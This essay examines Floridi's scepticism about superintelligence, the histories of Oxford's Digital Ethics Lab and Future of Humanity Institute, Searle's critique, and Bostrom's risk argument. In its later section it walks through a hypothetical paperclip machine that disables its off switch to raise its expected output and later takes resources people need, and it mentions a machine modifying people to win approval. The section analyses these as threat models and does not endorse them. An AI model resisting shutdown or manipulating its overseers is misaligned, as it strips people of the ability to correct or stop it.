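# Luciano Floridi, the Oxford Digital Ethics Lab and scepticism about superintelligence

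## Two Oxford groups with different questions about AI

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher who worked at the University of Oxford until 2023. He holds that superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work, is logically possible but too implausible to worry about. In 2017 he became the first head of Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab (DELab), a research group on the ethics and governance of digital technology. By then, another Oxford group, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, had spent several years studying superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction. Roughly, DELab asked how existing technology affects people and how to steer it, while FHI asked what could end or ruin humanity's future.

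### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that divides Floridi from Bostrom is older than either group. The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, put it forward in a 1965 paper on what he called the "ultraintelligent machine". He too was at Oxford at the time, with a research post at Trinity College, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The key passage is only a few sentences long, and Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) opens with it. In steps, it goes like this:

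1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

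The first three steps are true almost by definition. The fourth requires each generation of machines to be able to make the next improvement without running into some limit, and Good asserts this with the single word "unquestionably". He also assumes that somebody can build the first such machine, which is where Floridi disagrees with him. Danger comes up only in the proviso in step 5.

Good's ultraintelligent machine is roughly what Bostrom calls superintelligence, and many writers call the intelligence explosion "the singularity". This is why Floridi mockingly calls people who expect superintelligence and fear it will dominate us "Singularitarians".

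### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. It was based in the Faculty of Philosophy. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. They also wrote about existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

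AI became FHI's main focus partly by accident, as Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers on AI safety in the next two years. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. The programme became FHI's largest team. So when DELab launched in 2017, both groups had people working on how to govern AI, which FHI studied alongside philosophical questions about distant machines.

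In 2018, after the book came out, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, so a large part of the grant went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

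In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute attributed this to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg more bluntly describes "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff had a joke unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small, already approved grant into their account. These accounts come from people who had lost their institute, and Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

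The journalist Tom Ough also collected some criticism of the institute in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI manager, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford told Ough only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom reported a more specific reason, that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. The university had also suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. In August it found that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom said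 the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

Neither Floridi nor DELab has any part in these accounts of how FHI ended.

### Floridi and the Digital Ethics Lab

Floridi came to AI from a different background. Born in Rome in 1964, he trained in logic and the theory of knowledge, and wrote early books on philosophical scepticism, including one on the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. He then spent many years studying what information is and how living among digital systems changes the way people see themselves, work he calls the philosophy of information. He calls the environment that people now share with those systems the "infosphere". In May 2013 he became a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the university's department for research on the internet and society. His staff page, Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*, lists many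 advisory posts and funders, including the European Commission, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent. He also held a research fellowship at the Faculty of Philosophy's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, alongside which FHI had developed.

The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) announced the launch of DELab on 17 May 2017, with Floridi as its head. The lab was to tackle the ethical challenges of digital innovation by finding and enhancing its benefits and avoiding or mitigating its risks. It ultimately aimed to help design "a better information society: open, pluralistic, tolerant, equitable, and just". It promised foundational studies and advice to outsiders on ethics, governance and policy. Floridi said the work was urgent because digital change has a "direct and daily impact on millions of lives" and bad decisions may be hard to reverse. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who works on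 cyber conflict and the ethics of AI, was deputy director, according to her profile at Cyber Security Oxford.

The announcement lists 23 areas for the lab to study, from automation and algorithms through privacy and e-health to virtual reality. The list includes AI, machine learning and robotics, but not superintelligence or existential risk. The omission is only weak evidence of scepticism, because a lab whose members thought superintelligence quite likely, but were happy to leave it to colleagues across town, could have drawn up the same list.

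It is harder to establish when the lab ended. The OII's list of Floridi's posts has him as director of DELab from May 2017 to June 2021, and as professor until July 2023, when he left to found the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. But his Oxford college, Exeter, still called him director of the lab in June 2023, in *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023). The OII's dates are probably more reliable. The college may have copied an old biography. The biography on the OII's own page also still describes him as director, although the list further down the page has that post ending in 2021.

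The lab's yearbooks also suggest that the group had taken a new name by the time of the 2022 volume and carried on for a while, though this is an inference from book covers. In Springer's list of the series, the early volumes, from 2018 on, carry the name of the Digital Ethics Lab. The volume for 2022, which Francesca Mazzi edited, is called *The 2022 Yearbook of the Digital Governance Research Group*, though it still belongs to the series "Digital Ethics Lab Yearbook". Taddeo stayed in Oxford, where she became a full professor in 2023 and now leads the OII's group on digital ethics and defence technologies (Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*). Floridi's new centre at Yale took up an aim very like the lab's, to enhance the benefits of digital innovation while mitigating its risks (wording from the centre's website, quoted in Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new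 Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*).

### Searle's review of both books

The philosopher John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, was the first to discuss Floridi and Bostrom together. He was well known for arguing that a computer does not understand anything just by manipulating symbols according to rules. In the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books, he reviewed and rejected two new books from Oxford University Press, Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (listed in The New York Review of Books' *John R. Searle*).

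Searle argued against Bostrom that computers cannot rise up and kill people of their own accord, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard singled out this line in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). Floridi's book describes a fourth revolution in human self-understanding. Copernicus removed humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the living world, Freud from the centre of the realm of reason, and Turing from the centre of the world of information. Searle's objection to this was metaphysical. He thought it treated information as a basic part of reality, whereas he held that all information depends on conscious minds.

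Floridi answered in a letter, which his publisher also posted as *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*. He called Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He wrote that he had credited the fourth revolution to Turing, not to himself, and had never claimed that the world in itself is made of information, only that people today understand it in those terms. In a reply printed below the letter in The New York Review of Books, Searle quoted the book's statement that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". He added that if Floridi now meant only that our concepts of the world are informational, the claim was trivial, since all concepts are informational.

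Searle has a point about triviality, but the quotation is less damning than he suggests. The sentence before it in Floridi's book includes a condition, "once we interpret the latter informationally", where "the latter" is reality. That is roughly the qualification Floridi was insisting on, though oddly he didn't mention it in his letter.

Floridi and Searle hardly differed on whether machines think. Floridi wrote in his letter that digital systems cannot think or know, and that the pressing problem is what our surroundings are enabling them to achieve. Some months later, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he complained that Searle had taken him for a believer in "true AI", Floridi's term for machines with real, general intelligence, like those in films. He now called Searle an "AItheist", someone who denies that AI is possible and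 concludes that it raises no serious questions. The denial fits Searle, but the conclusion may not, since his rejoinder is about what information is and nothing in it implies that digital technology is unimportant. They resumed the argument in person at a conference of the New York Review of Books Foundation in October 2016, and Floridi later circulated a recording (*A discussion about AI between John Searle and Luciano Floridi*).

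Surprisingly, these texts hardly mention Bostrom. In the 2015 piece Floridi criticises Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk but does not name Bostrom. A footnote from 2022 cites *Superintelligence* and a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and recommends a critical review of both. Anyone who sets Floridi's arguments against Bostrom's is therefore to some extent constructing a debate that the two did not have in these texts.

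### The dates of Floridi's sceptical texts

Floridi made his case against superintelligence mainly in four pieces, which share many examples and some whole paragraphs. The first, the one with the AItheists, appeared in the spring 2015 issue of an American Philosophical Association (APA) newsletter. The Financial Times ran a newspaper version, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), on 25 January 2016. The best known, the essay that begins with Good, appeared in the online magazine Aeon on 9 May 2016. The longest is *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), in the Italian journal *Lavoro Diritti Europa*. In it, he equates true AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more usual term.

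DELab opened in May 2017, a year after the Aeon essay and about two years after the newsletter piece. If the OII's dates are right, Floridi stopped being its director a year before the 2022 article, so none of the four pieces dates from his time as director. He signed them as an Oxford professor and did not mention the lab.

The phrase "DELab's scepticism about superintelligence" is therefore misleading. The scepticism is Floridi's. It may well have influenced what the lab chose to study, as a founding head's convictions usually do, but the launch announcement does not commit anyone else to it. Floridi alone wrote a chapter on the future of AI in the lab's 2019 yearbook. In the 2022 article, he recalls his shock when someone in his own department argued that the singularity deserved to be taken very seriously because things once thought impossible had come true before. He writes that he tried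 and failed to explain why this was no argument.

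## Floridi's case that superintelligence is implausible

In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. Someone who walks in can panic about monsters, or switch on the light to avoid bumping into things. The monsters are evil ultraintelligent machines, and the real hazards are the serious mistakes people may make in designing and using ordinary ones.

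Floridi says two "churches" dominate the debate. In 2015 he listed three dogmas held by the first, the Singularitarians. They believe that superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of falling under its control, and that people alive now have a primary duty to prevent this or make the machine benign. In 2022 he loosened the first dogma to "likely or at least not impossible". This is odd, because he himself insists that superintelligence is not impossible. The other church is the AItheists, among whom he counts Searle.

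Floridi calls his own position the "boring middle". He argues that machines are not intelligent and that nothing in computer science suggests they will be. But they do more and more tasks better than people, and this is changing privacy, friendship, law, science and the way people think of themselves. A reader can accept his whole case against superintelligence and still think that AI matters enormously.

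### Mere possibility

Floridi grants that superintelligence could develop, in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. In the same sense, a relative you have never heard of could just have died and left you $10 million. He contrasts this with the "could" in "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell. In 2022 he added Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but there is no reason to believe it does. So those who expect superintelligence must point to something in present or foreseeable computer science that makes it even remotely plausible.

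This argument works against anyone who claims only that superintelligence can't be ruled out, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is improbable. We dismiss the teapot because we know how teapots get to places and that nobody has sent one into space. Dismissing superintelligence in the same way requires facts about AI. Floridi goes further than his argument allows when he compares true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe. Mathematicians can work out how long such a calculation would take, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

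He treats conditional warnings in a similar way. Stephen Hawking said that full AI could end the human race. Floridi agrees, and in 2022 even strengthens "could" to "would", but he adds that we would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Such a warning can be true without making full AI any more likely. Floridi concedes a lot by not disputing that superintelligence would be dangerous, because his whole case then depends on how unlikely it is.

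### Turkeys and the logistic curve

Singularitarians often appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi replied in the Financial Times that this measures computing power, not intelligence. He gave the example of his robot vacuum cleaner, which he said would get better at cleaning floors but would never book itself a holiday with his credit card.

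Floridi also borrows a joke from The Economist to show the problem with assuming a trend will continue. The average turkey weighed 13.2 lb in 1929 and over 30 lb in 2014. If this growth continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000.

The sums are right if growth is exponential. Going from 13.2 to 30 lb in 85 years means a growth rate of ln(30/13.2)/85, or just under 1% a year, which doubles the weight every 72 years. After another 150 years a turkey would weigh about 128 lb (58 kg). After 6,000 years it would weigh about 2 × 10²⁶ kg, more than 30 times as much as the Earth. But two weighings are not enough to establish that growth is exponential. A straight line through the same two points gives a weight of about 60 lb after 150 years and about 1,200 lb after 6,000.

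Floridi's point is that growth which looks exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve. The standard example is the logistic curve:

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time at which x reaches half the ceiling. The table compares this curve with the exponential curve it resembles at the start.

| Time before or after t₀, in units of 1/r | Logistic curve (% of ceiling) | Exponential curve (% of the same ceiling) |
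|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −2 | 12 | 14 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| +2 | 88 | 739 |
| +4 | 98 | 5,460 |

Someone with only the early data can hardly tell growth that will continue from growth that will level off, so past growth does not prove that superintelligence is coming. The curve also doesn't show where the ceiling is. If it is far above human ability, machines will reach superintelligence before they level off. Floridi gives a reason why transistors can't keep shrinking, since they melt when they are too small, but he gives no reason for a ceiling on what machines can do.

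### The tree and the moon

Floridi rejects the view that each new skill a machine gains is progress towards true AI. He compares this to trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, where the top of the tree is the end of the journey rather than a first step. He credits the image, from memory, to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He can't see how a mind would evolve out of the ability to park in a tight spot. He also argues that current technology has as much intelligence as an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros together still gives zero.

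The image of climbing a tree illustrates that progress on tasks need not be progress towards general intelligence, but it applies to AI only if today's methods are like the tree. To know that, we would need some sign that progress towards general intelligence has stopped, or a reason why it must stop. Floridi's reason is that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little about the brain. In a 2024 interview he added that we can't necessarily make brains just because nature did, since nature also made the solar system and we can't build one. This refutes the general rule that people can build whatever nature has built, but it gives no reason to think that brains are more like solar systems, which are out of reach because of their size, than like wings or eyes, which engineers have imitated in their own ways.

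### Syntax, dishwashers and Searle

Floridi's most philosophical argument is that computers process syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for combining them) but not semantics (what the symbols mean). In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, he imagined a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw on a transparent screen. The machine works behind the screen, where every piece is white, and only matches shapes. A viewer in front sees Raphael's *School of Athens* appear and can hardly help thinking that the machine knows which pieces are sky.

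Floridi has used a simpler comparison since 2015. If you find clean dishes in his kitchen, you can't tell whether he or the dishwasher washed them, but that doesn't mean he and the dishwasher work in the same way.

Floridi agrees with Searle about nearly all of this. Asked in the 2025 interview whether Searle's criticism still stands, he answered "Absolutely". He has even called the recording of their 2016 discussion not very interesting, because they agreed and had no real debate. But he rejects the AItheists' conclusion that there is nothing to investigate, because he thinks machines that succeed without understanding are new and important.

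The argument establishes that the right output doesn't prove understanding, but not that understanding is absent. We know that the jigsaw machine sees only white because Floridi put it behind the screen, but people disagree about whether language models are in that position.

Floridi's argument has a larger gap, because Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and a machine could meet that definition without understanding anything. Designing machines is a task like any other. If success at tasks requires no understanding, as Floridi holds, a lack of understanding does not prevent an intelligence explosion. He needs some limit on what mindless machines can do, and the closest thing to one in his work is enveloping.

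### Agency without intelligence

Floridi defines an agent as anything that interacts with its surroundings, learns from the results and can change its own rules. A river is not an agent, because it changes its valley but learns nothing from doing so. A sheepdog meets all three conditions and also has some understanding of what it is doing, as every successful agent did until recently. Floridi argues that AI has separated agency from intelligence for the first time, and he calls the result "agency without intelligence".

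Floridi argues that mindless machines succeed because people reshape the world around them, which he calls enveloping. The word comes from robotics, where the envelope is the space within which a robot works. Car makers, for example, build factories around their robots. A dishwasher is a box in which spraying water is enough to clean the dishes, and a driverless car relies on satellites and white lines on the road. People have also filled the world with sensors and data, often without intending to help machines work.

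His 2023 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the idea more precise by contrasting chess with football, a contrast the philosopher Massimo Durante discusses in a Syndicate symposium on the book. The rules of chess are constitutive, meaning that they define every legal move and chess does not exist without them. The rules of football constrain something people could already do, which is kick a ball. Floridi argues that when people can turn an activity into a game with constitutive rules, AI can produce its own training data and become the best player in the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Floridi expects AI to struggle in less structured surroundings.

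This is the most useful part of his case, because it predicts where machines will do well and where they won't. But it sets no fixed limit on what machines can do. In his reply to Durante, Floridi expects the pressure to turn natural environments into artificial ones to continue, and machines can take over each newly enveloped activity.

### His predictions against events

Floridi has made several testable claims, the best known of which was a bet that he won. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, before 16 July 2018. He wondered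 whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would take the same bet with a food they disliked. No program won the medal, and in 2022 Floridi reported that it had been a safe bet.

His claims about language have held up less well. In the Financial Times he described a question from the 2015 Loebner contest, in which a judge wrote that a car would not fit into a parking space "because it was too small" and asked which thing was too small. The program that won that year's consolation prize replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Such questions, called Winograd schemas, were meant to require common sense. Vid Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that several systems built on language models had passed 90% accuracy on these questions by 2019.

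In *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* (2020), Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with mathematical, semantic and ethical questions. They concluded that it was not designed to pass any of the three tests, and that treating it as the beginning of general AI was uninformed science fiction. The finding about GPT-3 was fair but covered only one model. In *AI and Its New Winter*, published the same year, Floridi discussed the prospect of another "AI winter", a period when the hype cools and investors become choosier. Investment has since grown enormously, but he set no date, so a winter could still come.

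The clearest failure came soon after the 2022 article, in which Floridi called the Turing test "a really, very low bar" that no AI had ever got over, and wrote that all programs kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, tested programs on students and paid online participants. Each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. Judges who could not tell the two apart would choose the program half the time. When the researchers instructed the models to play a particular kind of young person, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Without those instructions, they chose GPT-4.5 in 36%. They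 chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 23%.

GPT-4.5 even met the standard in Floridi's Financial Times piece, which requires a machine to fool the judge 70% of the time. That standard is stricter than Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes.

AI has since produced more striking results in mathematics. *Los genios de "lápiz y papel" contra la máquina insaciable* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the hardest problems in the field, and that the announcement made many specialists wary. The problem, known as Navier–Stokes, is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Credit for the method is in dispute. In May, an OpenAI model had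 disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026).

Floridi's theory fits the proofs better than it fits the chatbots. He had written that AI could become the best player of games with constitutive rules, and mathematics is such a game when software can check every step. Conversation is more like football, and he was wrong about what machines could do in conversation. But he had also predicted that machines would take on more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability.

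None of this refutes his claim that the machines understand nothing. Nor did he invent an excuse after a machine passed the Turing test, since in 2022 he had compared it to a driving test, which unsafe drivers sometimes pass. But he had also offered the test as a way to check whether AI was "getting any closer". If failing it was evidence that true AI was far away, passing it must be at least some evidence that it is nearer. He can treat the pass as weak evidence, but then the earlier failures become much weaker evidence too.

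### What could count against him

Floridi faults Singularitarians for holding a belief that evidence can't refute, and AItheists for keeping a "conveniently movable" list of things that computers cannot do. His own thesis is open to a similar complaint. No output can refute it, because he holds that a machine can do a task without understanding it, as a dishwasher does. In 2015 his examples of such tasks included landing aircraft and finding the best price for a fridge. By 2026 they included diagnosing illness and doing advanced mathematics, but his thesis had not changed.

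In the 2024 interview, Floridi came close to ruling out true AI by definition, whatever the evidence. He called "artificial intelligence" a contradiction in terms, like a happily married bachelor. Two years earlier, he had used the same example for something that cannot exist, and contrasted it with true AI, which he said could. Taken literally, the 2024 remark would make him an AItheist about whether machines can think, but it was probably just a joke about an unfortunate name.

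In the same interview, Floridi makes a more testable claim. He says a chess program will keep playing while the building burns down, because it has no other skills and no sense of context. A machine that copes with many situations for which nobody has prepared it or its surroundings would therefore be evidence against him. So would evidence from inside the machine that it uses something like the picture on the jigsaw and not just the shapes of the pieces. Floridi doesn't propose either as a test that would change his mind.

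A defender could answer that "agency without intelligence" is a claim about what understanding is, and that experiments have no more bearing on it than on Searle's argument. That seems to me a reasonable defence of the philosophy, but a thesis that is compatible with anything a machine might do gives us no reason to expect that machines won't surpass us.

### His position up to December 2026

Floridi has become more dismissive of superintelligence as AI has improved. In the 2024 interview he said that Singularitarianism had become a worse problem since ChatGPT. In 2025 he told Public Seminar that the singularity was "akin to astrology" and that critics should make fun of it, because debating it seriously would lend it credibility. He suggested, for example, pointing out how AI struggles with simple tasks, though this works only as long as AI continues to struggle with them.

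Floridi developed his alternative into a book, *La differenza fondamentale* (2025), published in Spanish as *Esto no es inteligencia* ("This is not intelligence"; Floridi, 2026). In *Luciano Floridi*, an ISSNAF interview dated 10 September 2026, he explains that the "fundamental difference" is between acting and understanding. He argues that a system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does, so responsibility stays with the people who design, buy and deploy it. On superintelligence, he refers to a column he wrote in February 2020, says he has not changed his mind, and adds "I told you so". He also remarks that predictions with dates can be checked, as his own can.

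His other statements that autumn are consistent with this. Fontevecchia's interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, *Luciano Floridi* (2026), presents him as holding that AI acts and produces effects without understanding anything. On 10 November, in Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa"* (2026), he spoke of a "good fear" of AI as an extremely powerful tool and named control, data and the environment as the real worries. In the latest statement, an interview posted in Portuguese on 3 December, Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), he calls the change AI brings "surprising", still objects to the word "intelligence", and attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed.

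## The case for taking the risk seriously, and its replies to Floridi

Bostrom developed a detailed argument for the theory of an AI apocalypse in papers and then in *Superintelligence*. Floridi attributes the theory to disinformation and greed, and his main sceptical texts hardly address Bostrom's argument.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom, kindness or an inner life. The legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, reduces the rest of the argument to three premises.

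The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Danaher has some sympathy for the objection that, if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and so, perhaps, to act on them. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence answers part of this objection, because a machine could work out that something is wrong and still have no goal that this discovery serves. But philosophers have long disputed whether knowing a moral truth is enough to move anyone to act, and Bostrom's critics can still argue that it is.

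Another premise, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different final goals will have similar intermediate ones. A machine is usually better able to achieve its final goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal from being changed, gets better at planning and acquires resources.

The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it would make a million a day for 1,000 days, but there is a 10% chance that its owners will switch it off after day 100. Its expected output is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910 million paperclips if it leaves the switch alone, and 1,000 million if it disables the switch. A machine that picks the higher number will therefore disable the switch, as long as doing so reduces its output by less than 90 million paperclips. It needs no fear of death or dislike of its owners to do this.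 Similar calculations favour buying more wire, then more factories, and eventually taking materials that people need to live.

Giving the machine a more modest goal may not help. Bostrom points out that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could keep spending resources on recounting them, because there would always be some chance that it had miscounted. But the example assumes that the machine, unlike a dishwasher, maximises a single number and has a picture of the world that includes its own off switch.

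The remaining premise is that the first superintelligence could get far enough ahead of everyone else to take control. Bostrom concludes from these premises that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He is warning about what could happen if somebody builds such a machine without solving the problem of controlling it, and his argument doesn't show that anybody will. He doesn't oppose all attempts to build one, and in a 2014 Reddit question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series*, he said it would be bad news to discover that superintelligence is physically impossible.

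### How fast a take-off could be

If machines went from human level to far beyond it over decades, people would have time to notice mistakes and correct them. Bostrom worries more about a fast take-off, which he defines as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. He expresses the speed of a take-off as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

I is the system's intelligence, and O is "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it. R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O rises with I, so we can take O = cI, where c is a constant. The growth of I then depends on how R changes. The table starts from I = 1 and measures time in units of k/c, where k is the constant value of R in the first row.

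| What happens to recalcitrance | Kind of growth | I at time 0.5 | I at time 0.9 | I at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (R = k) | Exponential | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Rises with intelligence (R = kI) | Straight line | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = k/I) | Faster than exponential | 2 | 10 | Infinite by time 1 |
| Rises without limit near a ceiling of 2 (R = k/(1 − I/2)) | Logistic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

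No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the third assumption would have to fail at some point, though possibly well above human level. The last row is the S-shaped curve that Floridi cites against the Singularitarians. He and Bostrom could both accept the equation and disagree only about R, which nobody has measured for a machine close to human ability in everything. So Bostrom's statement that a take-off "will likely be explosive" is a judgement about R that the equation alone does not support.

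### Aims without understanding

Floridi and Bostrom mean different things by "intelligence", which is why they appear to contradict each other about machines. For Floridi, intelligence requires understanding, while Bostrom means skill, which Floridi agrees machines are gaining. Bostrom's usual definition of superintelligence explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. In the Reddit session, he said he did not understand what consciousness requires of a computer well enough to have a strong view.

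Hibbard made the same point against Searle, who had argued that a malicious superintelligence is a danger only if its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. Hibbard replied that the danger of a machine lies in its behaviour, and that Google had worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe though nobody supposed they were conscious. He expected computers to run the whole world economy one day, and that could go wrong in many ways that don't depend on malice. A machine might, for example, learn to get approval by modifying the people who give it. Hibbard also expected people to use such machines to compete with one another, and to be careless because of the competition.

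This exchange was common enough by 2015 to have a label. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation devoted to AI risk, published a list of answers to sceptics, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015). He filed several of them, including one to Searle, under "consciousness confusion". The Finnish researcher Kaj Sotala later added a comment there to point out his own answer to Floridi, a three-page piece from 2016 in the APA newsletter that had carried Floridi's attack on the two churches. Sotala's *Academic Papers* lists it as "Response to Floridi on Dangers from AI".

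Hibbard's reply does apply to one step in Floridi's case. In 2015 Floridi argued that doing tasks better is different from thinking better, and concluded from this that "any apocalyptic vision of AI is just silly". That doesn't follow, because the paperclip machine only has to find effective means to an end, which doesn't require thinking in Floridi's sense.

Floridi's better answer is that machines have no aims of their own and people remain the cause of whatever machines do. He says the problem is "H.A.L.", Humanity At Large, rather than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bostrom could agree with much of this, since people gave the paperclip machine its goal and would be to blame for the result. But the disaster could still happen, just as a badly designed dam can burst even though its engineers are to blame.

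Floridi could strengthen his answer with his own theory of enveloping. AlphaZero plays chess to win, but it never tries to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can only consider moves on a chessboard. Bostrom's second premise applies only to a system that can plan in the wider world, where it could be unplugged. If such planning requires an understanding that machines can't have, Floridi can block Bostrom's argument, but he would need to explain why machines can do so much else without understanding. If it doesn't require understanding, what mindless systems can do outside an envelope is an empirical question.

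### How probable is probable enough?

The two philosophers also disagree about how likely a catastrophe must be before anyone should work on it. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compares their attitudes to speculation as a literary critic would. Floridi demands plausibility, which keeps superintelligence off the agenda. Bostrom replies in his book that refusing to estimate probabilities would "just hide" our ignorance "from view". Simeone likens the contrast to an old debate in geology over whether slow processes or sudden catastrophes shaped the Earth.

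The comparison is helpful, but Simeone makes Bostrom's position seem weaker than it is by suggesting that it rests on logical possibility alone. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), Bostrom argued that there was a "substantial probability" of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years. He also argued that the effects would be immense, and concluded that the prospect deserved serious attention. Floridi's teapot analogy doesn't answer this argument, because nobody thinks the teapot has a substantial probability of existing.

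Bostrom needs some grounds for the word "substantial". Part of his evidence is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey he conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The median estimate among its 170 respondents was a one-in-two chance that machines able to do most human jobs would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050. This evidence is weak, as Bostrom admits, because fewer than a third of the people invited replied and some of the groups they came from had a special interest in the subject.

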